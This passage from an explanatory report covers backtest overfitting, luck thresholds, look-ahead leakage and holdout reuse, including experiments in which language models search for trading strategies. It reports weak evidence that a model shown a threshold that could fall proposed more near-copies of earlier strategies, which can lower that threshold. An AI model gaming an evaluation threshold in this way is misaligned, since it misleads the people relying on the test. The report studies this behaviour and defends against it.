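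The optimists have a good case about published factors as a group, although much of the rise from 35% to 82.4% came from changing what counted as a replication. Their case offers little support to the hypothetical firm, because journal referees had already screened the published factors and many had an economic explanation. A program that tries 100 rules on the same five years of prices has neither advantage, so a hurdle of 1.8 would be far too low.

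### A language model's search with every trial recorded

Most firms can't say exactly how many strategies they tried. Gencay avoided this problem by building a system that let a language model test strategies only through software that recorded every test. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, proposed 100 strategies for trading large US stocks, and the system backtested them on data from 2017 to 2021. Including a few other tests, the system recorded 102 trials.

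The best strategy bet against stocks' recent price moves. Its in-sample Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. But the luck threshold for 102 trials was 1.21, so the deflated Sharpe ratio was only 0.86 and the strategy failed. From 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it gained 4.7%, while holding all the stocks gained 40.8%.

This search also shows the risk of reducing the trial count because many trials are similar. If Gencay had counted seven independent trials, the low estimate for similar searches, the threshold would have been about 0.66 and the deflated ratio about 0.99. The strategy would have passed easily just before its returns nearly disappeared. This is only one case, and four years of returns leave a wide margin of error, but it supports using the full count when in doubt.

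The probability of backtest overfitting for the same search was 0.01, which would normally be reassuring. Most of the 102 candidates lost money, and the winner kept beating them out of sample even though its returns had fallen almost to zero. The measure uses only ranks, so it can't distinguish a good strategy from the least bad of a poor group. For example, if 99 candidates lose money on trading costs every year and one rarely trades, that one will keep coming first without any skill.

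Gencay found the opposite pattern in a search over 39 exchange-traded funds holding stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies. The model's best strategy had a modest in-sample ratio of 0.37. The estimated probability of overfitting was 0.80, though this estimate was rough because there were only 20 candidates. The strategy then lost 21% from 2017 to 2025. The procedure had shown from the earlier data alone that the ranking was unreliable.

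An overseer should therefore use both measures. The deflated Sharpe ratio tests whether the winner's result is too high for luck to explain, while the probability of overfitting tests whether picking the winner was better than picking a typical candidate. The planted strategy, which could see future data, showed that neither measure detects leakage.

Other searches ended the same way. When Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, ran the stock search, its best strategy fell from an in-sample ratio of 0.44 to −0.33 on later data. Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 all found similar strategies, with deflated ratios of 0.15 to 0.29. The test rejected these strategies, which then gained 26% to 33%, less than holding all the stocks would have earned.

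### Correcting for luck during the search

All these corrections came after the model had finished searching. In the follow-up study, Gençay moved the correction into the search. After every trial, the software recalculated the luck threshold from the results so far. It accepted a new candidate only if that candidate beat both the previous best and the threshold, and it checked the final choice again.

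Of 37 searches with this rule, 36 found no strategy that passed. All 16 searches without it produced a strategy, but those strategies were weak. In the main stock searches with GPT-4.1, their median Sharpe ratio on later data was −0.22. The one strategy that passed had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data, but its 95% interval ran from −0.29 to 1.54, so even that result could have been luck.

The correction also allowed searches to stop early. In three searches, the software stopped once the threshold had been at or above the best result for three trials in a row. These searches ended after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full search. They also found nothing that passed.

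Adding mediocre strategies can lower a threshold that moves during the search. Suppose the hypothetical firm adds 300 strategies whose Sharpe ratios all equal the average of the first 100. The factor $K(N)$ rises from 2.53 to 2.98 because there are more trials, but the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because so many results now equal the average. The luck threshold therefore drops from 1.27 to 0.74, and the best strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.95, so it now passes even though the strategy itself hasn't changed.

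Gençay proved that this happens in general. When a search already has $N$ trials, adding one with an average result lowers the standard deviation by a fraction of about $1/(2N)$, but raises the factor by only about $1/(2N\ln N)$. At 100 trials, the standard deviation falls by 0.5% while the factor rises by 0.1%. Near-copies of mediocre strategies easily produce average results, and a search can fill up with them without anyone intending to cheat.

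Gençay tested two defences. The first sets a minimum value for the standard deviation before the search starts, based on earlier searches. The second never lets the threshold fall below its highest level so far. Gençay inserted 30 near-average strategies into 12 recorded searches. Without either defence, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18. It fell by 0.05 with the first defence and didn't fall with the second. However, under the second defence, an unusual experiment can raise the threshold permanently, which discourages trying very different ideas.

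Weak evidence suggests that language models respond to the incentive. When the model could see a threshold that could fall, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones. The share was 65% when it could not see the threshold and 64% when it saw a threshold that could only rise. Each figure is the median of only three searches, so the differences could easily be noise.

Replacing the full trial count with an estimate of independent trials would make the problem worse, because near-copies would then lower the threshold by reducing the estimated count as well as the standard deviation. Gençay therefore used the full count during the search and calculated the number of independent trials only afterwards.

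Both studies have a single author and examine one system. They used two language models and mostly daily price data, so they can't show that AI searches find nothing in markets generally. Gençay also didn't plant a genuinely good strategy in the follow-up study to see whether the correction would find it. That test matters because a rule that rejects almost everything would look equally good if there was nothing to find.

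### What strict tests reject

In *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, Zheng (2026) simulated searches with 40 candidate strategies each and gave five of them a real edge. Zheng compared choosing the candidate with the best past result against choosing only among those that passed four tests, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95. Each comparison used 400 simulated searches.

When the real edges were weak, with an expected t-statistic of 1.44, choosing the best past result picked a worthless strategy 24% of the time. None of the strategies that passed the four tests were worthless, but a strategy passed in only 4.7% of searches, while choosing the best past result found a good one in about 76%. When the expected t-statistic was 2.87, the simpler method was wrong only 1% of the time, and using the tests mainly meant missing good strategies.

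How strict to be therefore depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A fund about to invest borrowed money should be willing to miss many good strategies to avoid one bad one. A firm choosing which ideas to study further can use a lower threshold, since later checks will remove some mistakes. The hypothetical committee could reasonably refuse to fund its strategy at 0.70 and still pay for more testing.

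Zheng also found that a test can reject every strategy because of its setup. In simulations based on real Chinese exchange-traded funds, the deflated Sharpe ratio at first rejected every planted strategy, even those with a t-statistic of 4. Zheng had used total returns, and large market swings hid the strategies' own results. After Zheng subtracted the market's return, the four tests approved a good strategy in 98% of searches with planted strategies at a t-statistic of 4. A firm can check for this by planting an artificial strategy with a known edge among its candidates and seeing whether it passes.

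## Checking that the test did not leak its answers

Leakage can make results too good for luck to explain, so corrections for luck can't detect it. The strategy that Gencay planted received each stock's return for the next day, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. Testing the strategy on later data did not reveal the leak either. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in-sample and 51.5 out-of-sample, because the test supplied future returns in both periods.

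Gencay chose an extreme case, and a ratio above 10 should make any overseer suspicious. But a small leak can produce a believable result. The hypothetical firm's strategy beat cash by 15 percentage points a year, or about 6 basis points per trading day. A leak that added about 6 basis points a day would explain the strategy's whole record, and the risk committee could find it only by examining the data and the software.

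### How future information gets in

Wrong timestamps are a common cause of leaks. A database that stores only the date puts a headline from 16:05 next to the 16:00 closing price, so the backtest buys at a price set before the news came out.

Matching headlines to prices by date, instead of by publication time, turned the headline rule's loss of 6.7 basis points per trade into a gain of 32.0. Trades on headlines published after the close earned an average of 103.0 basis points when Wang matched by date, but lost 8.3 when Wang used publication times. Wang also sorted headlines into 22 kinds, such as bad earnings news. Five kinds seemed to predict the next day's return when matched by date, but none did when Wang used publication times.

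The time at which simulated orders are filled also matters. When Wang showed AI agents the evening headlines early but filled their orders at the next morning's opening price, their decisions were no better, because that price already reflected the news.

Some leaks do far more damage than others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, started with a sound test and added one fault at a time. For a simple statistical model (ridge regression) trading large US stocks, the sound test gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.68. The faults changed it as follows:

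| Fault added to the test | Change in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Trades at the day's opening price, using that whole day's prices and volume | +21.65 |
| Rolling averages that reach three days into the future | +19.43 |
| Data rescaled using averages from the whole period | 0.00 |
| Trades at the same closing price that the signal used | −0.03 |
| Links between stocks estimated partly from later returns | −0.05 |

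All five are mistakes, but an average over many years contains almost no information about next week's prices. A committee that finds a leak should therefore have the firm fix it and rerun the test before assuming that the result was false. The effect of trading at the closing price also depends on the data. It was small for Zhang and colleagues, who used only prices and volumes, but the same shortcut combined with evening news produced Wang's false profit.

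A list of companies can leak information too. Wang's test used 56 of the largest US companies as of 2026, which nobody could have identified at the start of 2020. The list includes Tesla, which had not joined the S&P 500 by then. Held in equal amounts through 2020, the 56 stocks returned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 fund. This survivorship bias can look like skill. The stocks the AI agents bought beat the S&P 500 fund by an average of 1.01% over the next 20 trading days, but the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%, so nearly all of the apparent skill came from the list.

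Selecting only stocks with complete price histories causes survivorship bias, because it guarantees that every stock survived. Even researchers who look for this bias can make the mistake. In *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026) used 180 stocks with complete price histories through 2024 and wrote that this eliminated concerns about survivorship. The mistake does little harm there because their study compares backtesting software. The proper fix is to use the list of companies as it stood on each past date, including those that later failed.

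Revised data cause a similar problem. Suppose a company reports a profit of $1.00 a share in February and corrects it to $0.60 in November. If the database keeps only the corrected figure, a backtest will avoid the stock in February because of an error nobody had yet discovered. The database needs to keep every version of each figure, with its release date.

Training and test data can also overlap when they seem separate. Suppose a model learns to predict returns over the next 20 trading days. If its training data run to the end of December and the test starts in January, the return it learns to predict for the last training day is earned mostly in January, so the model has learned from the test period. The firm can prevent this by leaving a gap between training and test data at least as long as the period each prediction covers. Yin and colleagues left 21 days between training and prediction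 in their machine-learning strategies.

### What a language model remembers

Answers can leak through a language model even when the data and code are correct, because the model's training text may describe the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the end of its training data, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55.

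Models differ a lot in how much they recall. The correlation for 2022 was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500, sometimes almost perfectly.

Recall doesn't always improve a model's forecasts. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts from price data were no better when Wang included the companies' names. But Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) found in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* that recall did help in predicting the next day's return from a headline.

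They first measured recall by giving Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and asking whether the stock went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. The stock rose as much as 318% that day.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether the model's forecasts worked better on the dates it recalled. On average, a forecast one step more favourable was followed by a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. One standard deviation more recall increased that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. In 2024, after the model's training cutoff, the extra accuracy disappeared. An overseer can run the same test on any model whose answer probabilities are available.

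Even vague recall can inflate a score a lot. Suppose a model would honestly give a 60% chance to an event that did happen. Its error is 0.4, and the squared error, a common way to score forecasts, is 0.16. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the squared error falls to 0.04. Half of the leaked information has produced 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general rule. If the forecast moves a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth, the share of the squared error removed is

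$$1 - (1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

so moving 30% of the way removes 51% of it.

### Keeping future data out of reach

Making future data unavailable is safer than relying on an instruction not to use them. Gencay's language model could build strategies only from an approved list of tools, none of which could use future data. The software calculated each signal from prices up to that day's close and started trading on it one day later. For each past date, it also chose the 200 stocks available for trading based on their recent trading volume, although it drew them from a fixed list of today's companies. That list still favoured companies that had survived, but this would have made the strategies look better, so it can't explain why they failed.

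Wang's software applied a similar rule to news. When a headline had a date but no time, the software treated it as arriving at the end of that day, so the missing time could make the news available late but not early.

*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) presents a program that automatically checks whether a test used data that were not yet available when a decision was made. The program records when each piece of data became available, which may be long after the date the data describe. A calculation that combines several pieces gets the latest of their times. If that time is after the decision, the program rejects the test.

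Fonseca proved that no program can determine for every possible test whether it leaked its answers, although a leak can always be demonstrated once someone finds it. The automatic check works when data arrive on a schedule that doesn't depend on their values, as most market data do. It caught all 33 leaks in a set of deliberately difficult cases, but wrongly rejected 15 of 20 clean tests. For example, it rejected a calculation that subtracted a future price from itself, which always gives zero. A firm using the check would need someone to review the rejections.

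### Replacing the future with random data

Another way to find leaks is to change the future and see whether the past changes too. Wang's version works on an agent that has already finished its backtest:

1. Record everything the agent saw and every reply it gave.
2. Choose a cut date and copy the market data.
3. In the copy, replace every price and headline after the cut with random ones.
4. Run the recorded replies through the copy, rebuilding what the agent would have seen up to the cut.
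5. Compare this with the original record. If even one character differs, information from after the cut reached the agent.

The procedure takes very little compute because it doesn't call the model again, but it can easily miss leaks. Wang tested it by planting four faults in recorded runs: matching news to prices by date, showing the next day's returns, reading headline times four hours early, and dating some headlines three days early. Planting each fault in four runs from each of three periods gave 48 leaks.

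Wang's software originally made its three cuts 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period. With these cuts, the check caught every leak in the 2020 and 2022 runs. In the 2026 runs, it missed all 12 leaks that reached only one day ahead, and caught only the headlines dated three days early. The agents made trading decisions every fifth day, and none of the 2026 cuts fell on a decision day. Three randomly placed cuts would all miss the decision days about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). When Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks, with no false alarms.

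An overseer should therefore plant a few known leaks before trusting a clean result. These should resemble the leaks that matter, since a check can miss kinds it wasn't tested on. A similar check missed 18 of the leaks in Fonseca's difficult cases, some because they fell between the dates it sampled. Another common check, which compares results across shifted windows of data, missed all 33.

Wang's check also can't detect survivorship bias, because it leaves the list of companies unchanged. Nor can it detect answers the model already remembers, because those don't pass through the data.

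### Hiding names and comparing dates

To make recall harder, Wang also ran each period with the identities removed. The software replaced stock names with labels such as S01 and dates with day numbers, rescaled prices to start at 100, and masked well-known people and products in the headlines. Across 43 pairs of runs, each with one ordinary run and one masked run, the ordinary runs returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because the agents held more stock.

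Hiding names is only a partial defence. A model might still recognize 2020 from the market losing a third of its value in 23 trading days. *MemTrial* (2026) found that hiding dates did not remove the advantage that language models had in periods before their training cutoffs. With dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini's portfolios beat an equal split among types of investment by 0.13 percentage points a month before its cutoff, and trailed it by 0.10 points afterwards.

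Zhang and Stadie show that such a drop can occur without memorization. They scored five leading models only on forecasting questions whose answers came after the models' training cutoffs, so none could have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the world near their cutoffs, and that knowledge goes out of date.

Zhang and Stadie propose two better comparisons. The first compares errors on questions from just before and just after the cutoff. A jump in errors at the cutoff suggests leakage, because memory of the answers should stop there, while useful background knowledge should fade gradually. The second uses another model whose training ended before the test period began. If the tested model's score drops by 0.06 and the other model's by 0.05, leakage can explain only the remaining 0.01, provided that both models'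 knowledge ages in the same way. Both methods detected leaks that Zhang and Stadie had planted in specially trained models.

Testing only after the training cutoff avoids the memory problem but leaves little data. Claude Haiku 5.5's training data run to June 2026 and Wang's market data end on November 11, so the test period is a little over four months. By Lo's formula, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over that period is about 1.6, so even an excellent strategy would be hard to tell from a worthless one.

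### When the software gets the sums wrong

The program that simulates the trades can also make a backtest wrong. Yin and colleagues ran 15 strategies through five backtesting engines, using the same prices and trading costs. For a strategy with no trading costs, all five gave identical results. With costs, total returns over five years differed by less than 0.75% for 12 of the strategies, but by up to 3.71% for one that reshuffled its whole portfolio every month. Each strategy's Sharpe ratio had the same sign in all five engines.

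The five engines agreed only after Yin and colleagues had corrected one of them and excluded three others. Backtrader, a popular free engine, divides the trading commission by 100 unless the user changes a setting. A commission entered as 18 basis points is therefore applied as 0.18, and the results still look plausible. NautilusTrader, which they excluded, stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without an error.

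Mistakes like these could make a losing strategy look profitable. Suppose the hypothetical firm's strategy trades half the value of its portfolio each day. At 18 basis points, that would cost 9 basis points of the portfolio a day, but Backtrader's default setting would charge only 0.09 basis points. A strategy that seemed to gain 6 basis points a day after costs would actually lose about 3.

Yin and colleagues recommend checking a backtest with at least two other engines, preferably ones that work in different ways. The committee can also ask for the number of days simulated and the fees charged, and check both by hand.

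## Testing on data the strategy has never met

A strategy can be overfitted even if its backtest has no leaks, so the next check is to run it on data that wasn't used to build or choose it. The hypothetical firm backtested all 100 candidates on its full five years of data, so it has none left for this check. It could instead try the strategy on an earlier decade or another country's stocks, or wait for new data.

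### From a sealed holdout to real money

The simplest option is a sealed holdout. Before any research starts, the firm sets aside part of its data, say the last of the five years, and lets nobody look at it. It builds and chooses a strategy using the other four years, then tests it once on the fifth. When discussing *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), Thomas Wiecki gave similar advice to users of Quantopian, a website where the public could write and backtest trading algorithms. He told them to hold back the latest six months of data, run the strategy on them once at the end, and discard the idea if it did badly.

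Six months is a short test. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would trail cash in about 24% of six-month periods, while a worthless one would beat cash in half of them. A longer holdout leaves less data for building the strategy. Bailey and colleagues point out that if the latest years are held out, the strategy is built without the data most like the future, and if the earliest years are held out, it is tested on the data least like the future.

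Researchers can spoil a holdout without testing anything on it, because they remember what markets did. Anyone designing a strategy today knows that large American technology stocks soared in 2023, and may favour rules that would have bought them. Bailey and colleagues also object that a holdout doesn't account for how many strategies the firm tried. That matters if the firm tests several candidates on the holdout, but if it tests only the one it has already chosen, the result is a fair estimate however many it tried before.

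Walk-forward testing gets more test data by imitating what the firm would have done in real time. The firm trains a model on the first two years and tests it on the third, then trains on the first three and tests on the fourth, and finally trains on the first four and tests on the fifth. This gives three years of test results instead of one, but the procedure takes more computing, and the earliest model has only two years of training data. If a researcher dislikes the result, changes the model and runs the procedure again, all three test years become in-sample data.

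Cross-validation tests the strategy on each year in turn, after training it on the other four. With market data it needs purging, which means leaving the same gap between training and test data as before, but on both sides of the test year. For a model that predicts 20 trading days ahead, purging removes about 40 of roughly 1,008 training days. If the model uses moving averages, the firm should drop a few more days after the test year, because the averages on those days include prices from the test year.

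Purged cross-validation wastes little data but is less realistic. A model tested on the second year has trained on the third, fourth and fifth, which no investor could have done. The method is therefore better for comparing ways of building a model than for estimating what the chosen model will earn. Purging too few days or rerunning the test until the result looks good makes the test unreliable.

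Paper trading runs the finished strategy on live data with pretend money. Future prices can't leak into the test, and a language model can't have memorized them. But collecting a year of results takes a year, and the simulated trades may get better prices than real orders would. A firm can spoil the test by restarting it after a bad month, or by running 20 strategies and reporting only the best.

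A short test on new data can also reward a bad strategy. The winner of Quantopian's first contest explained in the same discussion that the winning entry bought stocks from online lists of those that had done well during the backtest period. It did very well in the contest's one month of new data, then did badly when the market declined. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from one month of returns has a standard error of about 3.5.

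Trading a small amount of real money exposes the strategy to real orders, fees and delays. The firm can lose money, and small orders may get prices that large ones would not. If researchers adjust the strategy during the trial, the record combines results from different versions and is no longer a sound test of any one of them.

### How repeated looks use up a holdout

Each time a firm changes its strategy in response to a holdout result, the strategy can fit the noise in the holdout, even if the firm learns only one number per test.

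Suppose the holdout covers 250 trading days, and the market is equally likely to rise or fall on each. A strategy is a list of guesses about which it will do each day. A researcher submits 100 random lists and learns what share of days each got right. The best list will score about 58% by luck.

The researcher can get a much higher score by combining the lists. She reverses every list that scored below 50%, so that each is right on about 52.5% of the holdout days, and then uses the majority guess for each day. The combined list will be right on about 69% of the holdout days, but on only half of any new days. Its holdout score is about six standard errors above chance, so it would easily pass a correction for 101 trials. The correction fails because she used the scores of the first 100 lists to build the last one.

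Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout that gives away less information. Researchers can do anything they like with the training data, but they can query the holdout only through a program:

1. The researcher submits something to measure, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The program compares its average on the training data with its average on the holdout.
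3. If the two are close, the program confirms this and reveals nothing else.
4. If they are far apart, the program gives a figure with random noise added.

The number of questions a researcher can then test on the holdout grows exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the researcher doesn't overfit too often. The limit on overfitted attempts grows with the square of that size.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) solved a similar problem for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, limited how often teams could submit and how precise the scores were, and kept separate data for the final ranking. Under Blum and Hardt's method, a team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score, so the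 team can't learn from small changes.

With ordinary scores, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, $k$. With the Ladder and a test set of size $n$, it is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary error by 10, but the limit on the Ladder's error by only about 1.26. When Blum and Hardt attacked both systems with submissions designed to inflate the score, Kaggle's leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's had only a small bias. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards were nearly the same. A team with several accounts can weaken the Ladder's protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

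These guarantees are much less useful in markets. Both assume independent observations, and market returns often aren't independent. There are also too few observations. With 100 submissions and a million test images, the Ladder's error bound is 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring a constant factor. With the same number of submissions and 250 trading days, it is 0.26. A strategy that called the market's direction correctly on 53% of days would be very good, but it would beat a coin flip by only 0.03.

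Dwork and colleagues also offer a simpler rule that doesn't require independent observations. A firm that has received $k$ yes-or-no answers could have seen at most $2^k$ different sets of answers, so those answers can multiply the chance of a false pass on its next test by at most $2^k$. For ten answers, that limit is 1,024.

A committee can limit this by answering only "pass" or "fail" and closing the holdout for good after the first pass. Every answer before then is "fail", so there is only one possible series of answers, and 20 attempts multiply the chance of a false pass by at most 20. Even so, to keep the overall chance at 5% on a one-year holdout, the committee would have to require a Sharpe ratio of about 2.8, compared with 1.6 for a single attempt.

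### What happened after the backtest

Wiecki and colleagues studied 888 Quantopian algorithms with at least six months of data from after they were developed. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility, the largest fall from a peak, and whether the strategy hedged its positions were better predictors. The more backtests a user had run, the further the user's strategy fell short of its backtest, as one would expect from overfitting.

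The low R² partly reflects short records. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing every true ratio exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The backtests also contained useful information that their Sharpe ratios mostly missed. Wiecki and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on many features of each backtest, and it explained 17% of the variation among algorithms left out of its training. A portfolio chosen by the model also did significantly better than one chosen by backtest Sharpe ratio.

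Many Quantopian users were amateurs, but professionals' backtests have also been poor guides to live performance. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez examined 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks sold to clients. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018), gives a median fall in Sharpe ratio of 73%. The fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest.

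Only 18 of the 215 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios. Those 65 may have been no worse than the rest, because if every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31 and a live record of 4.6 years, about 54 would have had negative live ratios by chance. If every true ratio had been 1.20, the median in the backtests, about one live ratio would have been negative. The 2008 financial crisis doesn't explain the fall in Sharpe ratios between backtests and live trading. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62% when the researchers compared only the three years before and after each launch.

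Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, examined 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. After adjusting every strategy to a volatility of 10%, Liu found that the average return above cash fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after, or from a Sharpe ratio of 0.41 to 0.10. The sample left out strategies that institutions had tested but never launched, and including them might have made the fall larger. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data.

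Liu attributes much of the fall in returns to launch timing. Institutions often launched a strategy after similar strategies had done unusually well, and those conditions didn't last. Returns fell over four percentage points more for strategies launched after the best conditions than for those launched after the worst. Backtests lost almost all their predictive value when Liu measured live returns against those of similar strategies. Launches didn't coincide with each strategy's own best months, so institutions don't seem to have chosen the dates that way. The risk committee should therefore compare its strategy's recent results with those of similar strategies, and trust them less if the whole group has been doing well.

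### Separating overfitting from competition

A strategy can also decline because other traders discover the same pattern. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used timing to separate this from overfitting. They rebuilt 97 patterns from 80 academic studies and compared each one's returns in three periods:

| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
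|---|---|---|
| Data used in the original study | 0.582% | |
| After those data, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

(The estimated falls come from a regression that allows for differences between patterns, so they don't exactly match the averages.)

If a pattern was only noise, its returns should disappear as soon as the original data end. Competition should mostly begin later, when traders can read the study. Returns in the period between, which lasted 56 months on average, therefore give a separate estimate of overfitting. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall in that period as the most that overfitting could explain, because some traders probably learned of the patterns before publication. They attribute at least the further fall of 32 percentage points after publication to trading on published research.

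Trading data support this explanation. Trading volume in the affected stocks rose after publication, and investors placed more bets against the stocks predicted to do badly. After publication, returns were also lower for patterns in stocks that were easy and inexpensive to trade.

Returns in the first year after the original data ended were about the same as before, although they should have fallen at once if overfitting were the main cause of the early decline. For the rest of the time before publication, they were more than 0.20 percentage points a month lower than in the original data. McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for such short periods are unreliable, but the results leave open the possibility that overfitting explains less than the full 26% decline.

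*Why and how systematic strategies decay* gives more weight to overfitting. The year of publication was the best predictor of how much a pattern would decline, which fits either explanation. The other important predictors were signs of overfitting, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the signal. These findings don't necessarily conflict with McLean and Pontiff's, because what makes some patterns decline more than others may differ from what causes the average decline.

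The hypothetical firm hasn't published its strategy, so competition should reduce its returns less. But 26% is probably too small an allowance for overfitting, because the firm's strategy hasn't gone through the screening that published patterns get.

### Evidence that skill lasts

Most studies of fund returns find that good performance doesn't last. Liu's review cites research in which outperformance by hedge funds disappeared within a year. But Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, argue that percentage returns are the wrong measure. When a manager does well, investors add money until the fund is too large to earn the same percentage. They therefore measure skill by the money a fund extracts from markets:

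$$\text{value added} = \text{fund size} \times (\text{return before fees} - \text{benchmark return})$$

Peter Lynch's record at Fidelity's Magellan fund shows how much it matters whether performance is measured in percentages or dollars. In his first five years, Lynch beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million, or $0.8 million a month. In his last five, he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund grew to over $10 billion, so he added more than $20 million a month, over 20 times as much as before. His percentage returns alone suggest that his skill had faded or that he had been lucky.

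By this measure, Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average mutual fund added about $3.2 million a year, and that differences in skill between funds lasted up to ten years. In an earlier draft, they attributed about half of the average fund's value added to the diversification it gave investors, and the rest to choosing investments and timing trades. They also found in that draft that investors earned about the same after fees as they would have in index funds, so a skilled fund is not necessarily a better investment.

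This is evidence that not every good record is luck, but it concerns funds, whose managers can change their methods. A fund can add value for ten years without any single rule working that long. For the hypothetical firm, the main lesson is to track dollars as well as percentages. If the strategy beats its benchmark by 10 percentage points on $10 million and later by 3 points on $100 million, its annual gain over the benchmark has risen from $1 million to $3 million.

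### What one live year can show

Suppose the committee thinks there is a 20% chance that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 1 and an 80% chance that it is 0. The firm trades it with a small amount of money for a year and observes a ratio of 0.8, which sounds like a success. With normal returns, an observed ratio of $x$ over $T$ years is more likely under a true ratio of 1 than under 0 by a factor of

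$$\text{likelihood ratio} = e^{T(x - 1/2)}$$

For this year, that is $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. The committee began with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.35 gives 0.34, which is a probability of only about 25%. Other results would change its belief as follows:

| Observed Sharpe ratio | Belief after one year | Belief after five years at that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 13% | 2% |
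| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 53% | over 99% |

A ratio of 0.5 would not change the committee's confidence, however long it lasted, because it is equally far from both possibilities. With an annual ratio of 0.8, the committee would need about 12 years to become 90% confident.

Live trading can reveal a faulty backtest much sooner if the firm reruns the backtest on the days it traded and compares the results with what its real orders earned. Suppose the backtest omits 9 basis points a day in trading costs. If the strategy's returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year, or about 63 basis points a day, the firm would need about 196 trading days to detect the missing costs from live returns alone, at a t-statistic of 2. But most of the market's movements appear in both the real and simulated results, so they cancel out when the firm compares the two. If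 the daily difference has a standard deviation of 10 basis points, the firm could detect the missing costs in about five trading days.

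## Comparing the strategy with simple and random alternatives

A strategy can keep making money on new data without earning more than a simple alternative would. If the hypothetical firm's strategy mostly holds stocks while the market rises, it will pass a properly run holdout test, but so would an index fund. The risk committee should therefore find out how much of the profit the firm could have earned without the strategy, by taking known risks or by picking stocks at random.

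### Splitting a return into exposures and alpha

The earlier regression had only one exposure, to the whole market. Analysts usually add others for familiar investment styles. With momentum as a second factor, the regression becomes

$$R_t = \alpha + \beta_M M_t + \beta_W W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The new term, $W_t$, is the return on recent winners minus the return on recent losers. Each $\beta$ is the number of points the strategy tends to gain when that factor rises by one point and the other doesn't move.

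Suppose the firm runs this regression on its five years of daily returns and gets a $\beta$ of 0.5 for both factors. Over those years, the market beat cash by 14 points a year and recent winners beat recent losers by 6. The strategy's 15 points a year then divide as follows:

| Source | Calculation | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.5 × 14 | 7 |
| Momentum | 0.5 × 6 | 3 |
| Alpha | 15 − 7 − 3 | 5 |

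The firm could have earned most of the first 10 points from inexpensive funds. The other 5 points, the strategy's alpha, are less certain than the original 15. If the two factors explain 74% of the variance in the strategy's returns, the rest has a standard deviation of 5.1% a year. Over five years, alpha then has a standard error of 2.3 points and a t-statistic of 2.2, down from 3.35 for the whole return. The firm also had 100 candidates to choose from. If they had been independent and had no true alpha, the one with the highest estimated alpha would have had a t-statistic of about 2.5 on average.

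### What the regression can miss

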